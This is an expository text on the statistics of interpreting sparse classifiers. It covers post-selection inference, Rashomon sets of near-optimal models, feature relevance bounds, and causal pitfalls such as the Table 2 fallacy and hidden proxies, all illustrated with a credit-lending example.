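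Attributes with no correlation in the population can cause the same trouble. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 cases with 1,000 independent attributes. Two hundred of the attributes had a true weight of 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary least squares handles this problem easily, since its 200 largest weights almost certainly belong to the 200 relevant attributes.

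The lasso did much worse. In 100 simulations, the first false attribute entered after about 32 true ones on average, and always before 44% of the true ones had entered. By the time the last true attribute entered, the list included at least 22 false ones, and sometimes 54.

Zhao and Yu's condition helps explain these numbers. The 800 noise attributes are uncorrelated with the relevant ones in the population, but in a sample they have small correlations by chance. With 200 relevant attributes and 1,010 cases, the total for a noise attribute has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the total exceeds 1 by chance for about 35 of the 800.

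Su and colleagues prove that when a fixed fraction of independent attributes is relevant, no strength of L1 penalty can make both false selections and missed attributes rare, even if the data contain no noise. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for very sparse cases, where the relevant fraction shrinks towards zero. Su and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to shrinkage and show that a penalty on the number of attributes avoids it. This favours the fixed limits of Liu and Lodi when the search is computationally feasible.

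### Why ordinary p-values fail after selection

When an analyst refits the classifier on the selected attributes, most statistical software prints a p-value beside each weight. This is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the true weight were zero. The calculation assumes that the analyst chose the attribute before seeing the data.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants and 100 attributes that are all random numbers. Each attribute has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one falls below it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the lender keeps only the strongest attribute, that attribute will typically have a correlation of about 0.085 with default and a p-value of 0.007, and the printout won't show that it was picked from 100.

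Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 would be enough in this example but not for a lasso, because each weight also depends on which other attributes are in the formula, so the number of possible tests is far larger than 100. Confidence intervals fail for the same reason. In many of the simulations by Schemet and colleagues, intervals that treated the selected list as fixed contained the true weight much less often than they should have.

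### Methods that allow for the selection

The available methods answer different questions. Some give an interval for a weight, while others only limit the errors in the list.

| Method | Result | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | Interval for each selected weight | Independent cases | Only part of the data for each task |
| Selective inference | Interval for each selected weight | A selection rule with a known mathematical form | Sometimes infinitely wide intervals |
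| Score thinning | Interval for each selected weight | Independent cases, many more of them than attributes | Added noise |
| Debiased lasso | Interval for every candidate's weight | Few relevant attributes | One extra lasso per candidate |
| Knockoffs | Error rate for the list | A known distribution of the attributes | Little use for short lists |
| Stability selection | Error bound for the list | Interchangeable noise attributes | About 100 refits |

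Sample splitting is the simplest method. The lender selects attributes using half the applicants, then refits the classifier with those attributes and no penalty on the other half. The usual confidence intervals are valid there because those applicants were not used to select the attributes. A different split can select different attributes.

Selective inference uses all the data and compares the estimate only with estimates from samples that would have led to the same selection. Suppose an attribute enters if its estimated association is above 0.2 in size, and the standard error is 0.1. An estimate of 0.21 has an ordinary p-value of 0.036, because a noise attribute would reach 0.21 in 3.6% of samples. But a noise attribute would pass 0.2 in only 4.6% of samples, so 79% of selected noise attributes would have an estimate at least this large, and the corrected p-value is 0.79. An estimate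 of 0.4 would still have a corrected p-value of about 0.001.

Estimates just above the threshold therefore provide almost no evidence, and *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found that the intervals were often infinitely wide. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) explains that adding random noise before selection avoids this, but such methods usually need a separate derivation for each selection procedure.

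*Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (Perry, Panigrahi and Witten, 2026) describes a simpler method that works for logistic regression. The analyst first fits all the attributes without a penalty to estimate the variance of each case's class label (0 or 1), then draws a random number with that variance for each case. The lasso is fitted to the labels plus these numbers, and the refit uses the labels minus them. The covariance between the two versions of a label is the label's variance minus the random number's variance, which is zero. In large samples this makes the selection and the refit nearly independent, so standard confidence intervals are valid.

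In simulations with 40 attributes, ten of them relevant, score thinning gave narrower intervals than sample splitting. Perry and colleagues also studied smoking among 152 Glasgow students. In an ordinary logistic regression, boys had 0.30 times the odds of smoking that girls had (95% interval 0.11 to 0.81). With score thinning, and with attributes describing the friendship network included among the candidates for selection, the ratio was 0.43 (0.06 to 3.1). The difference was no longer clear, partly because the analysis adjusted for friendships and partly because the added noise widened the interval. Score thinning also changes the labels to values other than 0 and 1, which some standard lasso software rejects.

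The debiased lasso estimates how much the penalty has shrunk each weight and adds that amount back. In the earlier example of three uncorrelated attributes, it turns the lasso weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.08. When attributes are correlated, the method fits an extra lasso for each attribute to isolate the part that the others do not predict.

Its intervals describe weights in a formula with all the candidate attributes, whereas the first three methods describe weights in the selected formula. An attribute's weight can differ between the two formulas even with unlimited data. In an example from Schemet and colleagues, an attribute's weight is 0.8 in the full formula and about 0.95 when the formula leaves out another relevant attribute. A lender that wants intervals for the weights on its scorecard needs one of the first three methods.

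Knockoffs, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced, test the list against artificial competitors. The analyst creates a fake copy of every attribute that has the same correlations with the other attributes but no information of its own about the class. A lasso then receives both sets, and D_j is the size of attribute j's weight minus the size of its copy's weight. For a noise attribute, D_j is equally likely to be positive or negative, so large negative values show how many large positive ones are probably false. The analyst keeps attributes with D_j ≥ T, using the smallest T for which

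(1 + number with D_j ≤ −T) / (number with D_j ≥ T) ≤ target rate

The target is the average share of false attributes that the analyst will accept. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% requires at least ten selected attributes, so a five-attribute scorecard could never meet it. An attribute counts as false only if it adds nothing to the prediction once all the others are known, so a suppressor counts as a correct selection.

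Schemet and colleagues also tested repeating the selection inside every bootstrap sample and basing the intervals on the spread of the refitted weights. This generally brought coverage closer to the intended level, but the results varied between settings and have no theoretical guarantee yet. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) recomputed both selection frequencies and intervals on 100 subsamples of a breast cancer dataset. The lender could print both beside each weight, so readers of the scorecard would see that time in the job was selected in only 70% of the samples.

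## Comparing other sparse classifiers that fit equally well

Even when the data stay fixed, several classifiers can fit them almost equally well with different attributes or very different weights. A list of weights shows only one of these classifiers. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The near-optimal set, or Rashomon set, contains every classifier of a given type whose loss is within a stated margin of the lowest loss for that type.

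The earlier linear regression for days late is simple enough to work out by hand. In one version, the best standardised weights were 0.43 for this month's credit use and 0.03 for last month's. If the lender accepts a slightly larger error, each weight can move away from its best value by up to

√(allowed increase in squared error × VIF)

The VIF here is 10.3, so the ranges are wide.

| Allowed increase in error | Weight on this month | Weight on last month | Sum of the two |
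|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 to 0.72 | −0.25 to 0.32 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| 5% | −0.21 to 1.07 | −0.61 to 0.67 | 0.26 to 0.66 |
| 10% | −0.47 to 1.33 | −0.87 to 0.93 | 0.18 to 0.75 |

At a margin of 5%, either month can have a positive or negative weight, and the lender could drop either one. Only the sum of their weights is always positive. A confidence interval would narrow as the lender collected more data, but these ranges would not, because they depend on how much worse a fit the lender will accept.

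### Strong and weak relevance

An attribute that the lender can drop may still contain useful information. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, explain them in terms of the best classifier anyone could build if they knew the true probabilities:

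- An attribute is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes that classifier worse.
- It is weakly relevant if removing it alone does no harm, but adding it to some smaller selection of attributes would help.
- It is irrelevant if neither is true.

Their example has five yes-or-no attributes. The fourth is always the opposite of the second, and the fifth is always the opposite of the third. A case is in the positive class if exactly one of the first two attributes is true. The first attribute is strongly relevant because no other attribute can replace it. The second and fourth are weakly relevant because each can replace the other, and the third and fifth are irrelevant. Under one earlier definition of relevance, all five attributes are relevant, and under another, none are.

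Categories cause the same difficulty. If a classifier has a yes-or-no attribute for every category, including the baseline, the others determine each attribute. None of them is strongly relevant, even if the category is essential to the prediction. A suppressor, by contrast, can be strongly relevant without being associated with the class.

The best possible classifier may not be linear, and nobody knows the true probabilities. *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds* (Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues, 2017) adapts the definitions to a set of good classifiers. An attribute is strongly relevant to the set if every classifier in it uses the attribute, weakly relevant if only some do, and irrelevant if none do.

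### Feature relevance intervals

For linear classifiers, a computer can sort attributes into these three groups without listing every classifier. Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues (2019), in *FRI*, describe software that does so by calculating a feature relevance interval for each attribute:

1. Standardise the attributes and fit a support vector machine with an L1 penalty. Record its total hinge loss, ρ, and the sum of its absolute weights, μ.
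2. Accept every linear classifier whose hinge loss is at most ρ and whose absolute weights add up to at most (1 + δ)μ. The allowance δ is 0.001.
3. For each attribute, find the smallest and largest size of its weight among the accepted classifiers.
4. Compare the largest size with what a pure noise attribute can reach.

The limits in step 2 come from learning theory, where the hinge loss and the sum of absolute weights together give an upper bound on the error rate for new cases.

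Step 3 uses linear programming, a fast method for minimising or maximising a linear formula under linear constraints. The size |w_j| is not linear, so the program includes an extra variable u_j that must be at least w_j and at least −w_j. Minimising u_j makes it equal to |w_j|. Maximising u_j could make it exceed |w_j|, so the software finds the maximum size by solving one program for positive weights and one for negative weights, then keeping the larger answer. Each attribute therefore needs three linear programs.

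Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical. With a weight budget μ of 1, the support vector machine gives them a combined weight of 0.6 and gives x₃ a weight of 0.4. The classifiers below all produce the same scores.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum of absolute weights | Within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | No |

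If we ignore the tiny allowance, x₁ and x₂ each have an interval of 0 to 0.6, so both are weakly relevant. If nothing can replace x₃, its interval is 0.4 to 0.4, and it is strongly relevant. Without the budget, weights of 100.6 and −100 on the identical attributes would also be acceptable, and their intervals would have no upper limit.

The intervals alone don't show which attributes can replace each other. To find out, the analyst can fix one weight and recalculate the intervals for the others. If the weight on x₁ is fixed at 0, the weight on x₂ must be 0.6, and if the weight on x₁ is fixed at 0.6, the weight on x₂ must be 0. Pfannschmidt and colleagues did this with data from prenatal examinations for chromosomal abnormalities. Gestational age and the length of the fetus on ultrasound were both weakly relevant, but length became strongly relevant when they set the weight on age to its minimum,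 so a clinic could use either measurement.

In practice, the limits leave enough room for even a useless attribute to get some weight. For step 4, the software shuffles an attribute's values among the cases, which destroys its link with the class, and calculates the largest weight the shuffled version can have. It repeats this at least 50 times and sets a threshold that a new noise attribute should almost never exceed. If 50 shuffled attributes had largest weights averaging 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold would be

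0.04 + 3.5 × 0.01 × √(1 + 1/50) = 0.075

An attribute that cannot exceed 0.075 then counts as irrelevant.

Pfannschmidt and colleagues tested how well several methods find all the relevant attributes in artificial data with 30 attributes and 500 cases. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 when a method selects every relevant attribute and no others. Boruta is a method based on random forests.

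| Strong / weak / irrelevant attributes | FRI | Boruta | Elastic net | Stability selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 / 22 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 12 / 8 / 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 4 / 0 / 26 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 18 / 0 / 12 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0 / 20 / 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

Stability selection did worst when all the relevant attributes had substitutes, for the same reason that it can miss both months of credit use. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the elastic net, because any weight above 0.00001 counted as a selection, while FRI used its noise threshold. On five medical datasets, where the truly relevant attributes are unknown, the team fitted a logistic regression to the attributes each method selected, and no method was best on all five.

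A classifier can need a group of attributes even when each one is only weakly relevant. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, Göpfert and colleagues found that all 30 were weakly relevant and that removing any single one did not reduce performance. The measurements are ten properties, each recorded as a mean, a standard error and a worst value. With only the ten means, the F1 score barely changed, from 0.959 to 0.958. With only the ten standard errors, it fell to 0.889, and the standard error of the area became strongly relevant.

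The intervals also cover fewer classifiers than they may appear to. With δ = 0, only best solutions to the original fitting problem can meet both limits, so the intervals would cover only exact ties. With δ = 0.001, the penalised loss can be at most 0.1% above its minimum, so an attribute with a slightly worse substitute can look irreplaceable. Pfannschmidt, Jakob and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Relevance Bounds for Ordinal Regression*, make the allowance an explicit choice in a version for ordered classes. They also warn that the intervals are not generally reliable estimates of a "true" weight.

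### Collecting the best thousand classifiers

FRI explores different weights but not different limits on the number of attributes. To collect near-optimal classifiers with at most k attributes, Liu and Lodi have their branch-and-bound solver discard a branch only if every classifier in it must have a loss more than (1 + ε) times the best loss. For each set of attributes that can meet this threshold, the solver keeps the classifier with the best weights.

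If there are too many qualifying sets to store, the analyst can keep only the best N. Liu and Lodi used ε = 0.1 and N = 1,000. If more than 1,000 sets qualify, the solver proves only that it has found the best 1,000. The effective margin is then the gap between the first set and the thousandth, which may be much smaller than 10%. The analyst should report this gap.

They suggest three kinds of summary for each attribute:

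- The selection frequency is the share of the classifiers that use the attribute.
- The sign frequency is the share in which its weight is positive or negative. The analyst can also report the average and range of the weight, counting it as zero where a classifier does not use the attribute.
- The added loss is the rise in average logistic loss when the analyst deletes the attribute's contribution, w_j x_j, and leaves the other weights alone. Its minimum and maximum over the set show how much the attribute can matter.

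For the lender's first declined applicant, deleting the missed payments would lower the score from 1.35 to −0.05. If that applicant defaulted, the loss on this case would rise from 0.23 to 0.72. Averaging such changes over all applicants gives the added loss for one classifier. The lender should centre its attributes first, because otherwise deleting credit use would lower the average score by 1.6, and much of the added loss would come from underestimating everyone's risk.

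Liu and Lodi tested the summaries on the 1,000-attribute version of their artificial problem, in which neighbouring attributes are strongly correlated. Every hundredth attribute had a true weight of 1 and the rest had a true weight of 0. The attributes with the highest selection frequency and added loss were mostly the true ones, but attribute 599 appeared in place of attribute 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests they were nearly interchangeable. Someone who looked only at the best classifier would not know that attribute 600 was a serious alternative.

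As with resampling, the analyst should also count groups of substitutes together when computing selection frequencies. A weak attribute can distort these frequencies too. If nine attributes accounted for nearly all of the fit, any of the other 991 could fill the tenth place, and the thousand classifiers might differ in little else. The solver keeps only the best weights for each set of attributes, so the sign frequencies also miss variation like that in the credit-use table, where the attributes stay the same and only the weights change.

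The collection also lets an analyst choose a classifier by a second criterion without searching again. Liu and Lodi compared AUC and accuracy across 1,000 five-attribute classifiers for their drug-discovery data. A lender could look for the near-optimal scorecard with the best calibration or the cheapest inputs. The lender would again need separate cases to measure the chosen scorecard's performance.

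### Model class reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure importance by scrambling an attribute's values instead of deleting its contribution. The model reliance of a classifier on an attribute is

loss with the attribute scrambled / loss with the original data

A value of 1 means that scrambling the attribute does not change the loss, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the near-optimal set. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model of that type needs the attribute, and an analyst can discard it with little increase in loss. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on it.

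In the credit-use example with a 5% margin, model reliance on this month's figure ranges from about 1 to 3.6. Some near-optimal formulas don't use the figure, while others depend on it heavily because they subtract last month's use from it.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles an attribute only among cases with the same values of the other attributes. It measures how much a model depends on information that only that attribute contains. For this month's credit use, the conditional range is only about 1 to 1.1, because last month's figure contains most of that information. The conditional version also avoids impossible combinations of values, but exact matches are rare when attributes are continuous, so the analyst usually has to assume how the attributes depend on one another.

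The method can provide evidence about a proprietary model that outsiders can't inspect. Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible models to COMPAS scores and calculated how much any accurate one could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This is better evidence than ProPublica's single linear model, but it assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

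The extremes of a range are also sensitive to chance. The model with the highest reliance in one sample may have overfitted that sample, or its reliance may be the most overestimated. Fisher and colleagues derived guaranteed bounds that allow for this, but found them too wide to be practical and used the bootstrap instead.

### Near-optimal sets of trees

Much of the recent work on near-optimal sets concerns sparse decision trees, which classify a case through a short series of yes-or-no questions. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) score each tree by its share of misclassified cases plus a penalty for every leaf (end point), and look for all trees that score within a chosen margin of the lowest total. With ten attributes and at most four questions in a row, there can be more than a trillion such trees.

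The leading earlier program, TreeFARMS, requires the user to set the margin in advance. A margin that is too large may produce billions of trees, and one that is too small may produce hardly any. Arslan and colleagues instead generate the trees in order, starting with the best, so the user can stop at any point and have the best trees found so far. Their method was up to 100 times faster. *Falling Trees* (2026) points out that earlier methods for trees and similar rules do not consider class probabilities. Two trees that make the same number of errors may therefore give quite different risk estimates for the same applicant, which matters to a lender with a 20% cut-off.

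### Choosing the margin and the type of model

A 10% margin of error can admit formulas that fit much worse than the best one. In the credit-use example, the best formula explains 21% of the variance in days late, while a formula with 10% more error explains only 13%, a drop of more than a third.

The lender could base the margin on sampling error instead. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the usual 95% interval for a weight contains the values that raise the total loss by no more than 1.92 after refitting the other weights. With 1,000 applicants and an average loss of 0.35, this is a margin of about 0.5%. A 10% margin would allow 18 times as much extra loss and make the ranges roughly four times as wide. Or the lender could base the margin on how much accuracy it would give up for a cheaper or simpler scorecard. Either way, it should choose the margin before looking at the ranges and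 report results for at least one other margin.

An attribute's importance also depends on the type of model. In an example from Kohavi and John, a case is positive if the third attribute is true or if the first two are both true. All three attributes are strongly relevant, but a rule that can only join conditions with "and" is most accurate, at 87.5%, when it uses the third alone. Low importance in one type of model therefore doesn't prove that an attribute is useless. Fisher and colleagues allow a single set of models to include several types, such as linear models and small trees, and *CASHomon Sets* (2026) examines how importance varies across model types and their settings. For a lender committed to a points card, a set limited to points cards is more useful because it contains the alternatives the lender would consider.

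### Reporting a range instead of a ranking

Suppose the lender examines all scorecards with at most three attributes whose loss is within 1% of the best, and gets these standardised weights.

| Attribute | Scorecard in use | Range in the near-optimal set | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit in use | 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.95 | Strong |
| Missed payments | 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.85 | Strong |
| Years in present job | −0.3 | −0.45 to 0 | Weak |
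| Income | 0 | −0.4 to 0 | Weak |

Every good scorecard includes credit use and missed payments, while time in the job and income can replace each other. The reader learns more from this than from a ranking that puts time in the job third and income last.

The ranges for credit use and missed payments overlap, but their order may still be the same in every scorecard, because scorecards with a high weight on one may also have a high weight on the other. The lender has to compare the two weights within each scorecard, and should rank one attribute above the other only if the order is the same in all of them. This will leave some pairs unranked. In the terms of Caraker and colleagues' impossibility result, the lender gives up completeness to keep the ranking faithful and stable.

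The lender still has to take its reasons for declining an applicant from the scorecard it uses. But some applicants would get a different decision from an equally good scorecard. Someone with a high income who has just changed jobs might fail on a scorecard that uses time in the job and pass on one that uses income. The lender can find such applicants by scoring everyone with several near-optimal scorecards, and a loan officer can then review their applications.

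## Judging what weights say about causes and hidden proxies

An attribute's weight can mislead someone who wants to change the outcome, even if the weight is the same in every resample and every near-optimal classifier. Changing the attribute changes the score, but whether it also changes the outcome depends on why the attribute and the outcome are associated, and the fitting procedure uses only the association.

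### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether computer models could pick out pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One program produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

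Suppose that with ordinary care 20% of asthmatic patients and 10% of others would die, and that intensive care cuts the asthmatic patients' risk to 5%. If all asthmatic patients get intensive care and nobody else does, the records show death rates of 5% and 10%, and logistic regression gives asthma a weight of −0.75. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to compare the risks under ordinary care, where the weight would be +0.81. If it relied on the fitted weight, it would send home the asthmatic patients, who are at higher risk without intensive care.

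The negative weight is still correct as a prediction. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients already receive, while doctors would use the prediction to change that care.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. In another of Caruana's accounts, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said only that it was probably right, and added that people with asthma may seek help sooner. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project's data as records of 14,199 patients, all in hospital. Hospital admission therefore cannot explain the difference,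 but intensive care or earlier arrival could.

Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, listed the same assumption as a limitation of their rules. Neither paper mentions the asthma rule, but the assumption fails for attributes like asthma.

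The project's logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight. Caruana and colleagues note that an analyst could easily change it to zero or a positive number, but nobody could tell what similar patterns the more accurate neural networks contained. When they fitted a readable additive model to the same data, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. Editing a weight requires outside knowledge, because an analyst cannot estimate from these data how large the positive weight should be. Deleting asthma and refitting is risky, because related attributes such as wheezing may take over part of its negative weight.

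Including patients treated at home helps only partly. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper et al., 2005) included such patients and also counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as bad outcomes. Its best model recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Doctors had treated 132 of those 394 in hospital, so nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home.

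### The Table 2 fallacy

Even if every attribute in a formula is a real cause and no cause is missing, the weights can measure different kinds of effect. Suppose a cut in working hours makes borrowers use more of their credit limit, and both make them pay later. With all three quantities standardised, let the true relationships be

credit use = 0.5 × cut in hours + noise

days late = 0.3 × cut in hours + 0.4 × credit use + noise

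A cut in hours has a total effect of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, because part of the effect passes through credit use. The table shows the weights from three linear regressions on unlimited data.

| Attributes in the formula | Weight on cut in hours | Weight on credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cut in hours only | 0.5 | – |
| Credit use only | – | 0.55 |

The formula with both attributes gives the total effect of credit use, 0.4, but only the direct effect of a cut in hours, because holding credit use fixed removes the part that passes through it. To get the total effect of a cut in hours, the lender has to leave credit use out of the formula. If the direct effect were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the total effect would still be positive, at +0.1, but the weight on a cut in hours in the formula with both attributes would be negative.

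*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named this mistake after the second table of a typical medical paper, which lists all the weights from one regression. In the paper's example, a logistic regression predicts stroke from HIV infection, smoking and age. Age affects smoking, and both affect the chance of HIV infection. The weight on HIV is its total effect on stroke, but the weight on smoking leaves out any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely.

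An unmeasured cause can bias some weights and leave others correct. Suppose a hidden trait makes people more likely to smoke and, separately, to have a stroke. The weight on HIV is correct, because the trait is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the formula holds fixed. The weight on smoking includes some of the trait's effect. The weight on age is biased too, although age and the trait are unrelated. If smoking becomes more common with age, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to have the trait, so the formula counts some of the strokes caused by the trait as an effect of youth.

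*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a guide on the causal diagram website DAGitty, concludes that usually at most one weight in a formula is a total effect. But if researchers set several attributes independently and at random, every weight in a linear regression on them estimates a total effect.

The mistake has practical consequences. *Lost without a cause* describes a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people, in which current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than people who had never smoked. The regression also included existing illnesses, some of which smoking causes, so the weight on smoking may have left out much of its harm. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but according to *Lost without a cause*, some policies relied on one anyway. *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* examined one month of papers in three medical journals and found misuse in 25 of the 36 that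 used regression, though its definition of misuse covers more than this mistake.

### Zero weights and proxies

If a cut in hours delayed payment only by raising credit use, its weight in the joint formula would be zero and a lasso would drop it, but its total effect would still be 0.2. Income could therefore be an important cause of default even though the lender gives it zero weight.

A zero weight on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, is especially easy to misread when the lender has deliberately left that attribute out. Suppose the protected attribute has a correlation of 0.5 with late payment and 0.8 with a second attribute, perhaps one describing the applicant's neighbourhood. The second attribute has no other connection with late payment, so its correlation with late payment is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This is also its standardised weight when it is the only attribute in the formula.

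The protected attribute would have explained 0.5² = 25% of the variance in late payment. The proxy explains 0.4² = 16%, which is 64% as much. Using the proxy shrinks the difference in average predictions between groups by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for each standard deviation of the protected attribute.

Several weak proxies can together substitute for a protected attribute. Four uncorrelated attributes, each with a correlation of only 0.4 with the protected attribute, would together also recover 64% of the explained variance. Each would have a weight of 0.2, so neither the weights nor the individual correlations would look alarming.

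To detect this, the lender needs a sample of applicants whose protected attribute it knows. It can try to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's attributes and test the predictions on held-out applicants. This shows how much information the classifier's attributes together contain about the protected attribute. The lender should also measure how strongly the score is associated with the protected attribute, since the formula may use only some of that information.

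Neither test shows whether the second attribute is only a proxy or also predicts late payment in its own right. To find out, the lender has to add the protected attribute and refit the classifier, for this test only. The table compares the example with one in which the second attribute predicts late payment and the protected attribute adds nothing.

| Result | Second attribute is only a proxy | Second attribute predicts in its own right |
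|---|---|---|
| Its weight in the lender's formula | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation of the score with the protected attribute | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Its weight after the refit | 0 | 0.4 |
| Weight on the protected attribute after the refit | 0.5 | 0 |

The lender's formula is the same in both columns, so nobody could tell the two situations apart by reading it. The refit needs plenty of data, because a correlation of 0.8 makes the standard errors about 1.7 times as large. The refit also gives only conditional associations, so a weight of 0.5 on the protected attribute could reflect unequal treatment, differences in wealth or some other unmeasured cause.

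Dividing a gap between groups among its possible sources is harder still. One common method fits a separate regression to each group, then multiplies the difference in average attributes by one group's weights. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found that the choice of which group's weights to use can reverse the answer. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the gap when calculated with women's weights but reduced it by 0.7 points with men's, although the second figure could be due to chance. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both results.

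### What would justify a causal reading

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that treating attributions as causes requires a separate, explicit causal model. This is usually a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, like the three relationships among hours, credit use and late payment. An analyst uses the graph to decide which attributes to hold fixed when estimating each effect, so different effects may need different regressions. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and a good fit does not prove it.

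A graph also shows when an attribute predicts the outcome without causing it. The money Lending Club recovers after a default predicts default almost perfectly, but only because the default comes first. *FADO* (2026) uses five small graphs to separate such attributes from real causes. It then trains a neural network to estimate, from a table of data alone, the effect of changing each attribute. The network learns from simulated datasets in which these effects are known, so the accuracy of its estimates on real data depends on how closely the simulations resemble the real causes.

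An experiment needs fewer assumptions. The lender could raise the credit limits of a random half of its borrowers and compare defaults in the two halves. Some experiments would be unethical. For example, Cooper and colleagues rule out randomly sending pneumonia patients home. They suggest giving a random selection of doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They also cite a trial with 1,743 patients, which found that giving doctors predictions of this kind reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Such a trial can justify using a model, but it does not show that any particular weight is a causal effect.

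If an experiment is impossible, the analyst can ask how strong a missing cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In linear regression with one missing cause,

weight = true effect + (effect of the missing cause × its slope on the attribute)

In the proxy example, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it accounts for the whole weight and the true effect is zero. The lender would need information from outside the data to argue for a limit on the product's size. If it could argue that the product for credit use is at most 0.1 in size, a weight of 0.4 would imply a true effect between 0.3 and 0.5.

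### Bounds on importance with UNIVERSE

In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to an attribute's importance. Their method, UNIVERSE, puts bounds on how important the attribute would be to the best possible model if that model also received the unmeasured attributes.

Suppose the unmeasured attribute is whether an applicant has savings. The best model would then amount to two formulas, one for applicants with savings and one for those without. The analyst assumes a limit on each formula's loss across all applicants. If the chosen model type includes both formulas, they must belong to the set of all models within that limit. UNIVERSE computes the lowest and highest importance in this set, then widens the range to allow for sampling error and for differences in importance between the two groups. The analyst must also assume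 a limit on those differences.

On four datasets with simulated outcomes, the ranges contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of trials. However, Donnelly and colleagues set both limits to their correct values, which nobody would know in practice.

Donnelly and colleagues also applied the method to the FICO credit data, where the strongest predictor is a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies. The best small decision tree was 71% accurate, and every near-optimal tree relied on the purchased score. When they allowed for unmeasured attributes by admitting trees with 68% accuracy, at least one tree did not rely on it. They conclude that more interpretable attributes could easily replace the score and give applicants more meaningful feedback. But their result shows only that a replacement is possible under their assumptions, not that any available attribute would work.

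Donnelly and colleagues measure an attribute's importance by model reliance, which they calculate as a difference in loss instead of a ratio. A range that excludes zero would show that the best model relies on the attribute, as the pneumonia model does on asthma. It would not show what happens if someone changes the attribute.

### Advice to declined applicants

Lenders face this problem whenever they tell applicants how to improve. The earlier applicant owes $1,200 on a limit of $2,000. If they have been in their job for six years, their score is −1.2 and their predicted risk is 23%. The table compares three things they could do.

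| Action | New score | Predicted risk | Likely effect on the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off half the debt | −2.4 | 8% | Probably lower, by an unknown amount |
| Get the limit doubled | −2.4 | 8% | Little or none |
| Move to a better-paid job | −0.84 | 30% | Possibly lower |

The first two actions have the same effect on the score because the formula uses only the ratio of debt to limit. The third raises the predicted risk because the applicant's years in the job return to zero and the formula gives no weight to the higher income. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* gives a medical example, a formula for the risk of kidney failure. Lowering a patient's albumin-creatinine ratio, a measure of protein in the urine, lowers the predicted risk, but the new prediction is probably wrong.

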